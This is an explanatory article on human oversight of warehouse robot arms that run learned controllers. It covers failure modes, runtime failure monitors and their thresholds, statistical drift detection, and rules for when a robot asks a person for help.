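# Human oversight of robots with learned controllers: when to intervene, who does it, and how recommendations reach operators

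## Robots with learned controllers and the people who watch them

Human oversight of robots means watching machines that act on their own, deciding when to interrupt them, and putting things right when they fail. People have done similar work for decades in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. It has recently become harder because more of the robots that work near people run on learned controllers. A learned controller, which roboticists usually call a "policy", is software that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movements. It gets its behaviour from training data, whereas older controllers follow rules that an engineer wrote. Nobody can tell by inspecting it how it will handle an unfamiliar object, and its performance can drop without any part of the robot reporting a fault.

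Most of the practical questions about overseeing learned controllers come up in an imaginary warehouse cell with twelve robot arms. Each arm lifts items out of a bin and packs them into boxes, and all twelve run copies of one learned picking controller. A co-worker beside them refills the bins and clears jams. Remote operators in another building can look through the arms' cameras, give an arm advice or drive it by hand. A shift manager directs the whole team and decides what each arm and each person does next, including which orders go where, when the co-worker should free a stuck gripper, and when an arm should stop and wait for a mechanic.

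### What the controller learns, and where its knowledge ends

Most learned controllers for robot arms start by imitating people. People steer the robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. A neural network then trains on these recordings until it outputs roughly the command the person gave in each recorded situation. A vision-language-action model is a learned controller that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the blue bottle in the box", and outputs robot movements. Learned controllers are attractive mostly for economic reasons. According to the *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026), a test platform for factory assembly, a learned controller needs about 100 demonstrations for a new task, while the conventional approach needs thousands of labelled images, a lot of tuning and new programming for each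 movement.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a common loop in which the controller runs during operation. The controller takes in the current observation and predicts the next *h* movements, a batch that roboticists call an action chunk. The robot carries out the first *k* of them, and then the controller takes in a new observation and predicts a new batch. The robot does not correct for new camera input during those *k* movements, so if the co-worker nudges the bin partway through, the arm reaches for where the item used to be.

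The training data cover only some of the situations that the robot will meet. The gap between the conditions in training and the conditions in use is called distribution shift, and it can look minor to a person. Agia notes that vision-language-action models react to changes in the shape and position of objects, in lighting, in the wording of the instruction, and in features of the scene that are irrelevant to the task. The *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* describes a controller that failed after someone removed a red plastic block that had been in the background during training. The controller also failed when a cable was routed differently along the arm. The developers solved the first problem by cropping the images to the work area and the second by guiding the cable over pulleys. Both fixes were sensible, but the developers made them only after the failures had shown what needed fixing.

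More training data prepare a controller for more situations, but Agia argues that any deployed robot will eventually meet something its training did not prepare it for, because everyday settings keep changing. More data of the same kind would also not remove a second limit. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that human demonstrators are imperfect, so a controller that copied them exactly would copy their mistakes too.

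### How a small error grows within one attempt

Suppose one of the arms drifts five millimetres left of the path a demonstrator would have taken. The camera now shows a view slightly unlike any in the training data, so the controller's next command is a little less accurate than the last. That command moves the arm further off the path, where the view differs even more from the training data. Roboticists call this compounding error, and it makes the later parts of an attempt riskier than the start. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) observes that earlier moments have usually accumulated less error and so look more like the training data.

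Ross and Bagnell, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how many mistakes a controller trained on demonstrations can make in the worst case. Suppose an attempt lasts *T* steps, and the controller errs with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in situations that the demonstrator also visited. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number would be *T*ε. But a first mistake can carry the robot somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case the controller then errs at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of the *T* steps, with probability at most about ε at each, and can lead to a total of up to *T* mistakes, so the expected total can reach the order of *T*²ε. For a pick of 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes is 0.2 if they don't affect later steps, and at most 40 if they do.

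The ceiling assumes that the controller never recovers from a mistake, which is pessimistic for a controller trained on examples of recovery. On the other hand, the calculation treats each command as either right or wrong, while a robot's commands are continuous quantities such as positions and speeds. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with such commands, the error on some tasks grows exponentially with the length of the task.

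The effect of a small error depends largely on the physical state of the task. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) classifies the states in a task by whether a small injected error shrinks or grows afterwards. When a box slides along a wall into a corner, the walls correct a sloppy push, but a similar error can topple a bottle standing on its edge.

### Sudden failure and slow decline

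Degradation, a fall in the controller's performance, happens on two timescales. The fast kind occurs within a single attempt. For example, an arm reaches for a glossy bag, misjudges where the surface is, closes its gripper on the rim of the bin and drags the bin off the table. Agia cautions that such failures can come abruptly and without clear warning, and the person or system responsible for preventing the damage has seconds to act.

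A slow decline in performance spreads over many attempts. Gripper pads may wear smooth, a knock may shift a camera by a few millimetres, or a supplier may change the packaging. The share of successful picks might fall from 98 to 94 per cent in five weeks. Each dropped item looks like the occasional drops the cell has always had, so the decline shows only in the record of thousands of picks.

A robot can start to move differently even if its controller has not changed. Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, describe how motors heat up over hours of work and the supply voltage drops under load, so the same command produces a weaker, later or noisier movement than it did in training. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) addresses two similar faults, a constant bias in the motors and an offset in the encoders,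 the sensors that report the angle of each joint.

A sudden failure calls for a stop or a takeover, while a slow decline calls for somebody to find the cause. Retraining the controller on recent data can be the wrong response to a slow decline. If a camera mount has come loose, for example, retraining compensates for the camera's new position only until the mount slips again. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, discusses this problem in a section on learning from operation without concealing hardware drift.

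When twelve arms run on one controller, the manager can learn a good deal about where a problem lies by comparing them. A worn pad affects one arm, while new packaging affects all twelve on the same day. Sharing a controller also adds a danger, because a bad software update reaches all twelve at once. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, list the spread of unsafe knowledge through a whole fleet among the risks of robots sharing what they learn.

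### From the controller to a human decision

Between an arm that is about to fail and a person who does something useful about it lies a chain of six links.

1. The controller moves the arm.
2. A monitor, which is software, scores while the robot runs how likely the controller is to fail. It has only the attempt so far to go on: what the robot has sensed and what it has done.
3. An alarm is the event of that score crossing a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of attempts that would have succeeded on which the monitor raises an alarm all the same.
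4. An intervention is any action that interrupts or replaces the controller: a stop, a reset, a piece of advice, direct control by a person. Some interventions need nobody. A fallback is a simple behaviour that the engineers approved beforehand, such as a protective stop, and the robot can carry it out alone.
5. A next-action recommendation is a system's proposal of what the operator or manager should do now.
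6. The person then decides, and may accept the proposal, change it or reject it.

For example, arm 7 in the cell might close its gripper on the same shrink-wrapped pack three times. The monitor's score rises above the threshold, the arm goes into a protective stop, and a remote operator's screen shows the camera view with a proposal to put the pack aside for hand packing. The operator sees that the pack is fine but a strip of loose film has stuck to the gripper, so the right response is to send the co-worker.

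Here, an operator is anyone on site or remote who answers a robot's requests or takes control of it, so a co-worker who presses the stop button is an operator for that moment. Some systems rely partly on delegation software, a program that decides whether a person or an automated controller has control. A few papers call this program an "AI manager", which is easy to confuse with a human manager.

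Even if every earlier step works, the operator can still respond wrongly to a recommendation or to the lack of one. Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, or failing to check when no alarm sounds. Under-trust means rejecting a correct recommendation, or intervening on a robot that is doing well. These errors need opposite corrections, so a measure that reduces one can easily increase the other.

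### Who decides when to step in

Robot-learning researchers came to the question of intervention through their work on training controllers. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed the method now known as DAgger as a remedy for compounding error. The learned controller operates the robot, an expert supplies the correct command for each situation the robot reaches, and the controller is retrained on the enlarged data. This closes much of the gap between the situations in the demonstrations and those the controller encounters, but the expert has to label a great many of them. Later methods therefore use a person's help only at some moments, which either a person or the system must choose.

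*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) distinguishes human-gated from robot-gated supervision, a distinction the field still uses. In human-gated supervision, the person watches the robot and decides when to step in. In robot-gated supervision, the robot runs until it meets a criterion, such as an unfamiliar situation or a high estimated risk of failure, and then signals for help.

Human-gated supervision needs continuous attention, which is demanding with one robot and close to impossible with twelve, but the person may notice something that no designer thought of. Robot-gated supervision frees the person for other work, which is the reason *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) gives for wanting it. However, it depends on the criterion for requesting help, and when the monitor misses a failure, nobody is asked to look. The same paper notes that a threshold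 fixed in advance fits badly once the controller has changed, and that the system also needs a rule for when the person should hand control back.

In the warehouse cell, the co-worker can see and hear the nearest arms and steps in unasked, while the remote operators mostly wait for requests. An arm at the far end of the row is out of the co-worker's sight, so it relies only on its monitor.

### Supervisory control, Bainbridge's ironies and levels of automation

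Human-factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, described the remote operator's job long before robots learned from data. The engineer Thomas Sheridan calls it supervisory control. A person sets goals and limits for a computer, which runs the process through its own sensors and motors while the person watches and adjusts now and then. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain that the term comes from the likeness to a supervisor with staff. The supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. One supervisor can oversee many computer-controlled subsystems.

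The 1984 volume divides the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from what happened so as to plan better. Sheridan's later essay in *Automation* adds a sixth, diagnosing the problem, between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis seems to deserve its own step, as in the case of the strip of film on arm 7. According to the 1984 volume, an ideal system would also alert the supervisor to conditions that need attention and suggest possible actions, or at least set out the likely results of each. Alarms and next-action recommendations are modern versions of these functions.

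Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains why the job is so hard to do well. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the rest, including the rarest and most difficult. One of these tasks is watching for faults, but even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to take over the watching, and someone must then notice when the alarm stops working.

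The operator must also be able to take over, but manual skill fades without use. So does the operator's sense of what the process is currently doing, which plant operators in Bainbridge's day built up by coming to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift. An operator who must act at once has very little information when something has already gone wrong and the task demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

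Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck, and not all of her argument carries over to a picking cell. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but a picking arm can usually freeze at little cost, so its operator has time that a pilot lacks. Bainbridge herself recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Other parts of her argument apply more strongly to a picking cell than to the systems she described. She warns that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the trend is out of control. An arm that grips again after each slip hides a worn pad in this way, and the records show only slightly slower picks. She also writes that "automatic systems should fail obviously", which learned controllers do not do unless they are designed to.

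If full automation leaves people with such a bad job, a designer may want to automate less of the work, or different parts of it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. It separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. At the lowest level of the scale for decisions, the computer offers no help. At successively higher levels, it suggests a single option, acts if the person approves, and acts unless the person vetoes in time. At the highest level, it acts and ignores the person.

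The cell's monitor automates the analysis almost completely. On the scale for decisions, the proposal on the operator's screen is in the middle, and the protective stop is near the top because the arm freezes without waiting for the operator's approval. Moving the proposal up one level, so that it takes effect unless the operator objects within ten seconds, would save time whenever the proposal is correct. But in the case of arm 7, it would have sent a good pack to hand packing and left the film on the gripper.

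The framework describes such choices well, but its ability to predict what operators will then do is more doubtful. In a reply to the human-factors researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match real-life observations.

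## Detecting that a learned controller is degrading

A monitor for the arms in the warehouse cell needs a score and a threshold. The score determines which failures the monitor can detect, and the threshold determines how many good attempts also trigger an alarm. Detecting a slow decline requires counting failures over a few hundred picks, because neither the score nor the threshold helps much.

### Disagreement among planned movements

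Many recent controllers produce an action chunk by starting from random noise and refining it, so the same camera image can lead to a different chunk each time. A monitor can draw a batch of chunks from one image and measure how much they disagree. An older method is to train several models separately and compare their outputs. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the long-standing default, but training and running all the models takes a lot of compute.

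Variance can be a misleading measure of how much sampled plans disagree. Suppose an arm can grasp a bag by either end, and the ends are 10 centimetres apart. If half of the plans go to each end, the variance is 25 square centimetres, although every plan is good. If the plans scatter evenly between the ends, with no clear target, the variance is only about 8. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore use entropy, which measures how widely the plans spread over distinct options. If the 10 centimetres are divided into ten bins, the two clean grasps have an entropy of 1 bit and the even scatter has 3.3 bits, so the scattered plans get the higher score. Their monitor, FIPER, calculates the entropy for each movement in the chunk and adds up the results. It then sums these totals over a short window of recent plans, so that a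 single uncertain moment has little effect.

A controller's new plan can also conflict with its previous one. Agia's monitor Sentinel checks for this where successive plans overlap. If a controller plans 16 movements and the arm carries out 8 before the next plan, the last 8 movements of the old plan and the first 8 of the new one cover the same moments. Sentinel draws a batch of each, calculates a statistical distance between the two batches, and adds up these distances from the start of the attempt. The total soon becomes high if the plans keep switching between passing a box on the left and passing it on the right.

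Agia calls this score STAC. In a simulated pushing task, it was the only score with a balanced accuracy above 90 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed attempts that set off an alarm and the share of successful attempts that don't, so random guessing gets 50 per cent. Calculating the batches is slow, though. When Xu and colleagues drew 256 plans at every step, STAC took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for their own preferred score.

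### Unfamiliar inputs

Other scores measure how far the current camera images and joint readings are from those of successful attempts. One popular method, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The first keeps its random initial weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on data from successful attempts. The score is the difference between the two outputs, which is small on familiar inputs and larger on unfamiliar ones.

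FAIL-Detect, a monitor by Xu and colleagues, can use many different scores. The most consistent, logpZO, comes from a network that learns to turn observations from successful attempts into standard Gaussian noise. If the network maps a new observation unusually far from zero, that observation is probably unlike the training data.

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks, such as passing a hammer from one arm to another, and on two real ones. In one real task, a pair of Franka arms folded a towel. In the other, they set a fallen cup upright and wiped up the spill. The best score for each condition averaged about 76 per cent balanced accuracy in simulation and 74 per cent on the real arms. These averages somewhat overstate the accuracy a user would get, because a user has to choose one score beforehand.

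The main weakness of these scores is that they can raise false alarms, because a controller can often cope with unfamiliar inputs. Agia tested a box-closing controller on boxes with dimensions outside its training data, and it succeeded in 41 per cent of attempts. Three monitors that compared the images with earlier ones raised an alarm on all of those successes. STAC, which depends only on the controller's plans, raised no alarm on 93 per cent of them.

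FIPER deals with the problem by combining two signals. It uses random network distillation on the controller's internal encoding of the image to detect whether recent inputs are unfamiliar, and it checks whether the sampled plans disagree. It raises an alarm only if both are true, so it doesn't raise one when the arm smoothly handles an unfamiliar package or when the plans for a familiar one briefly disagree. However, it can miss a failure when the surroundings are familiar and the plans all agree on the wrong place.

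### Lack of progress

A robot arm can stall above the bin, or put an item in the wrong box, while its plans remain consistent. In tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC caught only 44 per cent of them. Sentinel therefore runs a second check in parallel, using a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images. The model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and classifies the attempt as fine or failing. Together, the two checks caught 93 per cent of these failures. The false alarm rate on successful attempts also rose by 7 percentage points, because an alarm from either check is enough to flag an attempt.

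On the box-closing task, GPT-4o classed every successful attempt as a failure when Agia gave it a single image, but it classed 91 per cent of them correctly when given the video. It took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is far too slow for a bin sliding off the table but acceptable for a stalled arm. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably judge the videos better.

Agia also tested Sentinel on a real mobile robot that pushes a chair into place. Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised a false alarm on one of ten successes. The result is encouraging, but ten failures are too few to rule out a true detection rate of about 75 per cent.

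### Classifiers on internal representations

If developers have recordings of both failures and successes, they can train a classifier to tell them apart. *SAFE* (2025) does this with the internal features of a vision-language-action model, which are the numbers in its last layer before it outputs a movement. In a plot of these features, failing attempts from different tasks fall in the same region. When a robot dropped a pot halfway through a task, for example, its features moved into that region. The classifier has only one or two layers, and training it requires only the final outcome of each attempt, so nobody has to mark when an attempt went wrong.

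In the main test, the developers ran three vision-language-action models on simulated tasks and withheld some of the tasks from the classifier's training, three out of ten in one set. On the withheld tasks, the classifier reached an average AUROC of 78, compared with 74 for the best alternative. AUROC is the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 50 is equivalent to random guessing.

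*FARM* (Pei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) takes its features from a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. It leaves the world model unchanged and trains only a small classifier with 33,985 parameters on top. In a comparison with 15 other monitors on 500 simulated attempts at ten tasks, *FARM* reached an AUROC of 84 on the seven tasks that appeared in training, compared with 78 for the classifier from *SAFE*. On the other three tasks, *FARM* fell to 65, slightly below the 67 reached by a simple version of STAC that draws one plan per step. Adding 35 labelled attempts for each new task raised *FARM*'s score to 74.

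Moving to a different robot was harder still. On 778 recorded attempts by a Franka arm, the classifier scored 52 without retraining, hardly better than guessing, and 76 after retraining on labelled attempts from the same arm. On another arm, the PIPER X, it scored 96 after retraining. But Pei and colleagues scored each of those attempts from its last frame, when the failure had usually already happened, so the 96 is little evidence that the classifier can give early warning. In simulation, the AUROC was 75 after the first quarter of an attempt and 83 at the end.

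These results suggest that a ready-made classifier is unlikely to work well for the warehouse cell. The developers would need to record and label a few dozen good and bad picks for each new kind of task.

### Predicted consequences of a movement

Because a robot may look fine until a movement ruins the attempt, *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tries to catch such movements before the robot makes them. It first trains a detector to rate how much a camera image looks like failure. In the training data, the target rating rises steadily from 0 to 1 over each failed attempt and stays at 0 for each success. A second network takes the proposed movements and the detector's encoding of the current image, and predicts what the encoding will be after those movements. The detector rates this predicted encoding too, and the system raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted rating is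 too high.

The prediction depends on the movements. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with movements from a different attempt at the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76.4 to 66.5 per cent.

They also tested the main alternatives on the same recordings from a real robot running π0.5, a vision-language-action model that takes 67 milliseconds to produce a plan. The results below are balanced accuracies in per cent, and the times include planning time for any score that depends on the plan.

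| Monitor | What it scores | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes | Milliseconds per check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAC | Consistency of successive plans | 61 | 72 | 55 | 224 |
| logpZO | Unfamiliar inputs | 65 | 89 | 63 | 77 |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar inputs and disagreement | 51 | 76 | 80 | 225 |
| SAFE | Internal features | 69 | 89 | 68 | 67 |
| ReAP | Present and predicted images | 71 | 90 | 80 | 81 |

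ReAP comes first or ties for first on all three tasks. However, its own developers ran the comparison, and ReAP and SAFE were trained on recorded failures while the other three monitors were not. The differences between tasks are also larger than most differences between monitors. For example, FIPER ties for the best result on cubes but does no better than chance on cloth.

The ranking also depends on how much an early alarm is worth. In three of four simulated settings, FIPER's balanced accuracy matched or exceeded ReAP's, but its alarms came later. With the OpenVLA controller, FIPER's alarm came on average 81 per cent of the way through a failed attempt, and ReAP's came after 33 per cent, counting a missed failure as 100 per cent. An operator who has to catch a falling bag would prefer ReAP, while one who only sorts out failed picks afterwards might prefer FIPER. Published rankings can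 narrow the choice, but the developers still have to test the candidates on recordings from their own cell.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Most of these monitors get their threshold from conformal calibration, a method that needs only successful attempts. For a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it works like this:

1. The developers freeze the controller and the score, and record 99 successful attempts that played no part in training either of them.
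2. For each attempt, they note the highest score it reached at any moment.
3. They sort the 99 numbers from smallest to largest.
4. They multiply 99 + 1 by 0.95, which gives 95, and take the 95th smallest number as the threshold.
5. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

If a new successful attempt comes from the same conditions as the 99, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 in the combined list. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent. This limit holds for any score, even a useless one, so it does not measure how many failures the monitor catches.

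The 5 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 attempts the developers might have recorded. For the one set they have, the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 2 and 10 per cent. Smaller sets widen this range. A 5 per cent target needs at least 19 attempts, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score among them. Agia used ten for the chair-pushing robot, and with ten, even setting the threshold at the highest score guarantees no better than 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

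A fixed threshold is also crude, since scores tend to be low at the start of an attempt and change as it goes on. Xu and colleagues let the threshold vary over time. They split the calibration attempts into two parts and use the first to calculate the average score and its spread at each moment. For each attempt in the second part, they find the largest excess over that average, measured in units of the spread, and apply the ranking rule to these numbers. On a task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, where a successful attempt took 151 steps on average, this change moved STAC's average alarm from step 352 to step 119.

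All of this assumes that new successful attempts resemble the calibration attempts, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. Xu and colleagues deliberately broke it. In one task they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula next to it, and in the other they replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one. The controllers still succeeded in more than half of the attempts. But with thresholds set under the familiar conditions, most scores performed worse, and some set off an alarm on nearly every success. Many of those successes were slow or jerky, so a few of the alarms may have been warranted.

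Setting new thresholds from successful attempts in the changed conditions helped. In the cell, though, somebody first has to notice that the conditions have changed and collect those attempts. Updating the controller also changes the scores, so it requires recalibration too. Some changes do less damage. In simulation, the original thresholds still worked well after the researchers raised the camera by 10 centimetres in the middle of an attempt.

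Operators also cannot tell from a 5 per cent false-alarm rate alone whether an alarm is worth acting on, because that depends on how often the controller fails.

### Gathering evidence at every step

The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a barrier function, a learned danger score for the robot's state, is valid. It needs no calibration attempts. The score is at least 1 outside a safe region and, if the barrier function is valid, does not rise on average from one step to the next. A persistent rise is therefore evidence that something has changed, such as the way a motor responds to commands.

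A standard significance test with a 5 per cent error rate, repeated at each of 300 steps, would raise false alarms in far more than 5 per cent of attempts. Anytime-valid testing avoids this by keeping a running bet against the claim. The bet's total, *M*, starts at 1. At each step, the monitor sets a stake λ using only past data, observes the change δ in the danger score, and multiplies *M* by 1 + λδ. The stake is small enough that *M* never becomes negative. If the claim is true, δ is zero or less on average, so *M* cannot grow on average, however the stakes are set. By Ville's inequality, the probability that *M* ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. Raising the alarm when *M* reaches 10 therefore keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most 10 per cent, even though the monitor checks at every step.

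The evidence takes time to build up. The alarm comes after 48 steps if each step multiplies *M* by 1.05, or after 25 if the factor is 1.10.

In results from October 2026, Cao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm running π0.5 on three tasks. In 180 attempts they introduced a fault, either rotating the direction of the commands by 90 to 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. The arm left its safe region in 83 of these attempts without a stop, compared with 19 when the alarm triggered a protective stop. None of the 30 attempts without a fault set off an alarm.

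Many of the remaining failures happened before enough evidence had accumulated to detect them. The arm left the safe region within 35 to 39 steps, or just under two seconds at 20 steps per second, when a force of 25 newtons pushed the hand in the drawer task and under the larger rotations in a task with a bowl.

These figures come from a setting that produces earlier alarms. The threshold for *M* started at about 3.7 instead of 10 and rose during the attempt, which loosened the guaranteed bound from 10 to about 27 per cent. With a constant threshold of 10, the arm left the safe region in 40 attempts instead of 19. The danger score also used 134 exact coordinates from the simulator, including object positions, which a real arm would have to estimate from its cameras. The bound applies to alarms raised while the barrier function is valid, which are not quite the same as alarms on picks that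 would have succeeded.

A monitor that accumulates evidence therefore needs to be paired with a simpler check for the fastest failures, such as a fixed limit on force or position that can stop the arm after a single reading.

### Counting failures over many attempts

The simplest way to notice that an arm's success rate has fallen from 95 to 90 per cent is to count failures, provided that something, such as a scale under the box, records how each pick ended. In a block of 150 picks, an arm with a 95 per cent success rate fails 7.5 times on average, and one with a 90 per cent rate fails 15 times. Chance typically moves these numbers by three or four in either direction. An alarm set at 13 failures would go off in about 4 per cent of blocks if the success rate were still 95 per cent, and in about 75 per cent of blocks if it had fallen to 90. With blocks of 300 picks and an alarm at 23 failures,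 the figures are about 3 and 93 per cent.

So it takes roughly 150 to 300 picks to notice the fall. It takes more if the 95 per cent is an estimate from a short earlier period, or if failures come in clusters, since one bad batch of packaging can cause a string of drops even if the controller hasn't degraded. Comparing two periods of equal length, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching the fall, requires about 340 picks in each period.

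It makes sense to track the success rate both for each arm and for the whole cell, because the time needed to detect a fault depends on whether it affects one arm or all of them. If each of twelve arms makes 200 picks an hour, one arm completes a block of 150 in 45 minutes, and the whole cell completes one in under four minutes. Pooling the picks is therefore the quickest way to detect a problem that affects every arm, such as new packaging that is harder to grip. But if a single arm has a worn gripper pad, the pooled success rate falls only from 95 to about 94.6 per cent. Detecting that drop would take about 17,000 picks across the cell, or some 1,450 per arm, about ten times as many as with a separate count for each arm.

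However, separate counts bring more false alarms. With twelve arms and a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm in each block, a false alarm would come roughly every hour and a half. A betting method much like that of Cao and colleagues reduces the problem. The total starts at 1, doubles after each failure, and is multiplied by 0.947 after each success. Each factor is the outcome's probability at a 90 per cent success rate divided by its probability at 95 per cent. The total resets to 1 whenever it falls below 1, because a long run of successes would otherwise hide a later decline.

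Statisticians call this version a CUSUM chart. The resets remove the strict bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but false alarms can still be made rare. With the alarm threshold at 1,000, the chart takes about 300 picks on average to detect the fall and raises a false alarm less than once in 50,000 picks. Across all twelve arms, that is less than one false alarm per 20 hours of operation.

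Even a good chart of failures can miss the kind of hidden fault Bainbridge warned about. An arm with a worn pad, for example, may grip again and complete the pick, so the record should include the number of regrips and the time each pick takes.

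## Deciding when an alarm should lead to an intervention

A monitor's score estimates how likely an attempt is to fail if nobody intervenes, but the decision to intervene also depends on how the attempt would go if somebody did. Suppose the monitor correctly raises an alarm for arm 3 and arm 9 in the warehouse cell, which both have an 80 per cent chance of failing. Arm 3 is losing its grip on a bag, and letting go and starting again would probably work. Arm 9 is pulling at a pack wedged under the rim of the bin, and it will fail however often it restarts.

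In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with software agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The researchers replayed each attempt up to a chosen point and tried three actions from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and giving up. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 per cent of cases and giving up in 48 per cent.

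More accurate probabilities don't solve this problem. Recalibration adjusts a score so that attempts given an 80 per cent chance of failure do fail 80 per cent of the time, but it leaves the attempts in the same order, so a threshold can only pick out the same groups as before. For one score, recalibration cut the average gap between predicted and actual failure rates from 0.463 to 0.006 without improving the decisions. Decisions did improve when the predictor was trained on the results of intervening instead of on whether the agent failed. With everything else unchanged, average regret (the difference in value between the best available action and the chosen one) fell from 0.51 to 0.09.

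Such training data are hard to get for robots, because nobody can return a real arm to the situation it was in just before it dropped a bag. For years, roboticists therefore used simpler rules to decide when a robot should ask for help.

### Separate thresholds and a budget for requests

The best-known of these rules aim to limit how much of a person's time the robot takes. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *LazyDAgger* that much of this time goes into switching between robot and human control, because the person has to stop other work, take over the robot and understand the situation. Each intervention involves two switches, one to human control and one back. If each switch takes *L* units of time and each command takes one unit, ten two-command interventions take 20*L* + 20 units, while two ten-command interventions take only 4*L* + 20.

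An earlier method, SafeDAgger, predicts how far the robot's next command will differ from the one a person would give. It hands control to the person when the predicted difference rises above a threshold and takes control back when it falls below the same threshold, so control can switch back and forth when the prediction is near that value. To avoid this, LazyDAgger uses a lower threshold for returning control than for requesting help, much as a thermostat turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Once the person has taken over, LazyDAgger also stops using the prediction, because it can compare the person's actual commands with the ones the controller would have given.

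In ten trials of each method, an ABB YuMi robot had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. LazyDAgger succeeded eight times with 21 switches of control, and SafeDAgger succeeded twice with 53. The person gave more commands under LazyDAgger (43 compared with 34), so LazyDAgger saves time overall if a switch takes more than about 0.28 times as long as a command, as it does in almost any real workplace.

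*ThriftyDAgger*, from the same laboratory, lets the user set how often the robot asks for help, such as at 1 per cent of time steps. It scores each moment for novelty, measured by how much several copies of the controller disagree, and for risk, a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will not complete the task. The robot asks for help when either score exceeds its threshold. For a 1 per cent target, each threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores from all the states the robot has visited so far. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, novelty triggered requests at 1.15 per cent of steps and risk at 0.79 per cent, both close to the target. Control returns to the robot only when the risk is below its median and the robot's commands are close to the person's.

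After training with ThriftyDAgger, the controller completed 73 of 100 attempts without help, compared with 57 when the person decided when to step in during training and 48 with LazyDAgger. In a study where ten people each supervised three simulated robots, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with LazyDAgger.

A budget controls how often the robot asks for help, but not whether the help is worth the interruption. With a budget of 1 per cent, the robot asks at roughly the riskiest 1 per cent of moments, whether its controller fails in half of its attempts or one in a thousand. A fixed budget makes more sense during training, when each correction also supplies new data, although *Physical AI* notes that the data help only if the corrections are accurate and cover the relevant failures. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) replaces the trigger with a model that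 evaluates progress on the task, but still collects corrections up to a fixed budget. For a robot in daily use, developers also need to know what each intervention would achieve.

### The recoverability horizon

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, got around the problem of rewinding by working in simulation. They ran two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, through 1,562 attempts at manipulation tasks, of which 262 failed. Every 8 or 10 steps, they saved the complete state of the simulation and the controller. They later restored these checkpoints and either let the controller continue or first ran a scripted recovery of 20 or 30 steps, in which the arm freezes, puts down anything it is holding and pulls back before the controller resumes. They ran 128,340 replays in all, with small random disturbances to the arm's commands that made the replays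 differ.

The recoverability horizon is the latest checkpoint *t* at which at least one available response *a*, if started then, still has a good enough chance, *Q*(*t*, *a*), of completing the task in the time left. "Good enough" means at least a chosen level τ, which was 50 per cent in the main results. If no checkpoint qualifies, the failure has no horizon. The researchers estimated each chance from 4 replays, or 16 where the result was close. They made the estimates deliberately cautious, so two successes out of four, for example, did not count as a 50 per cent chance.

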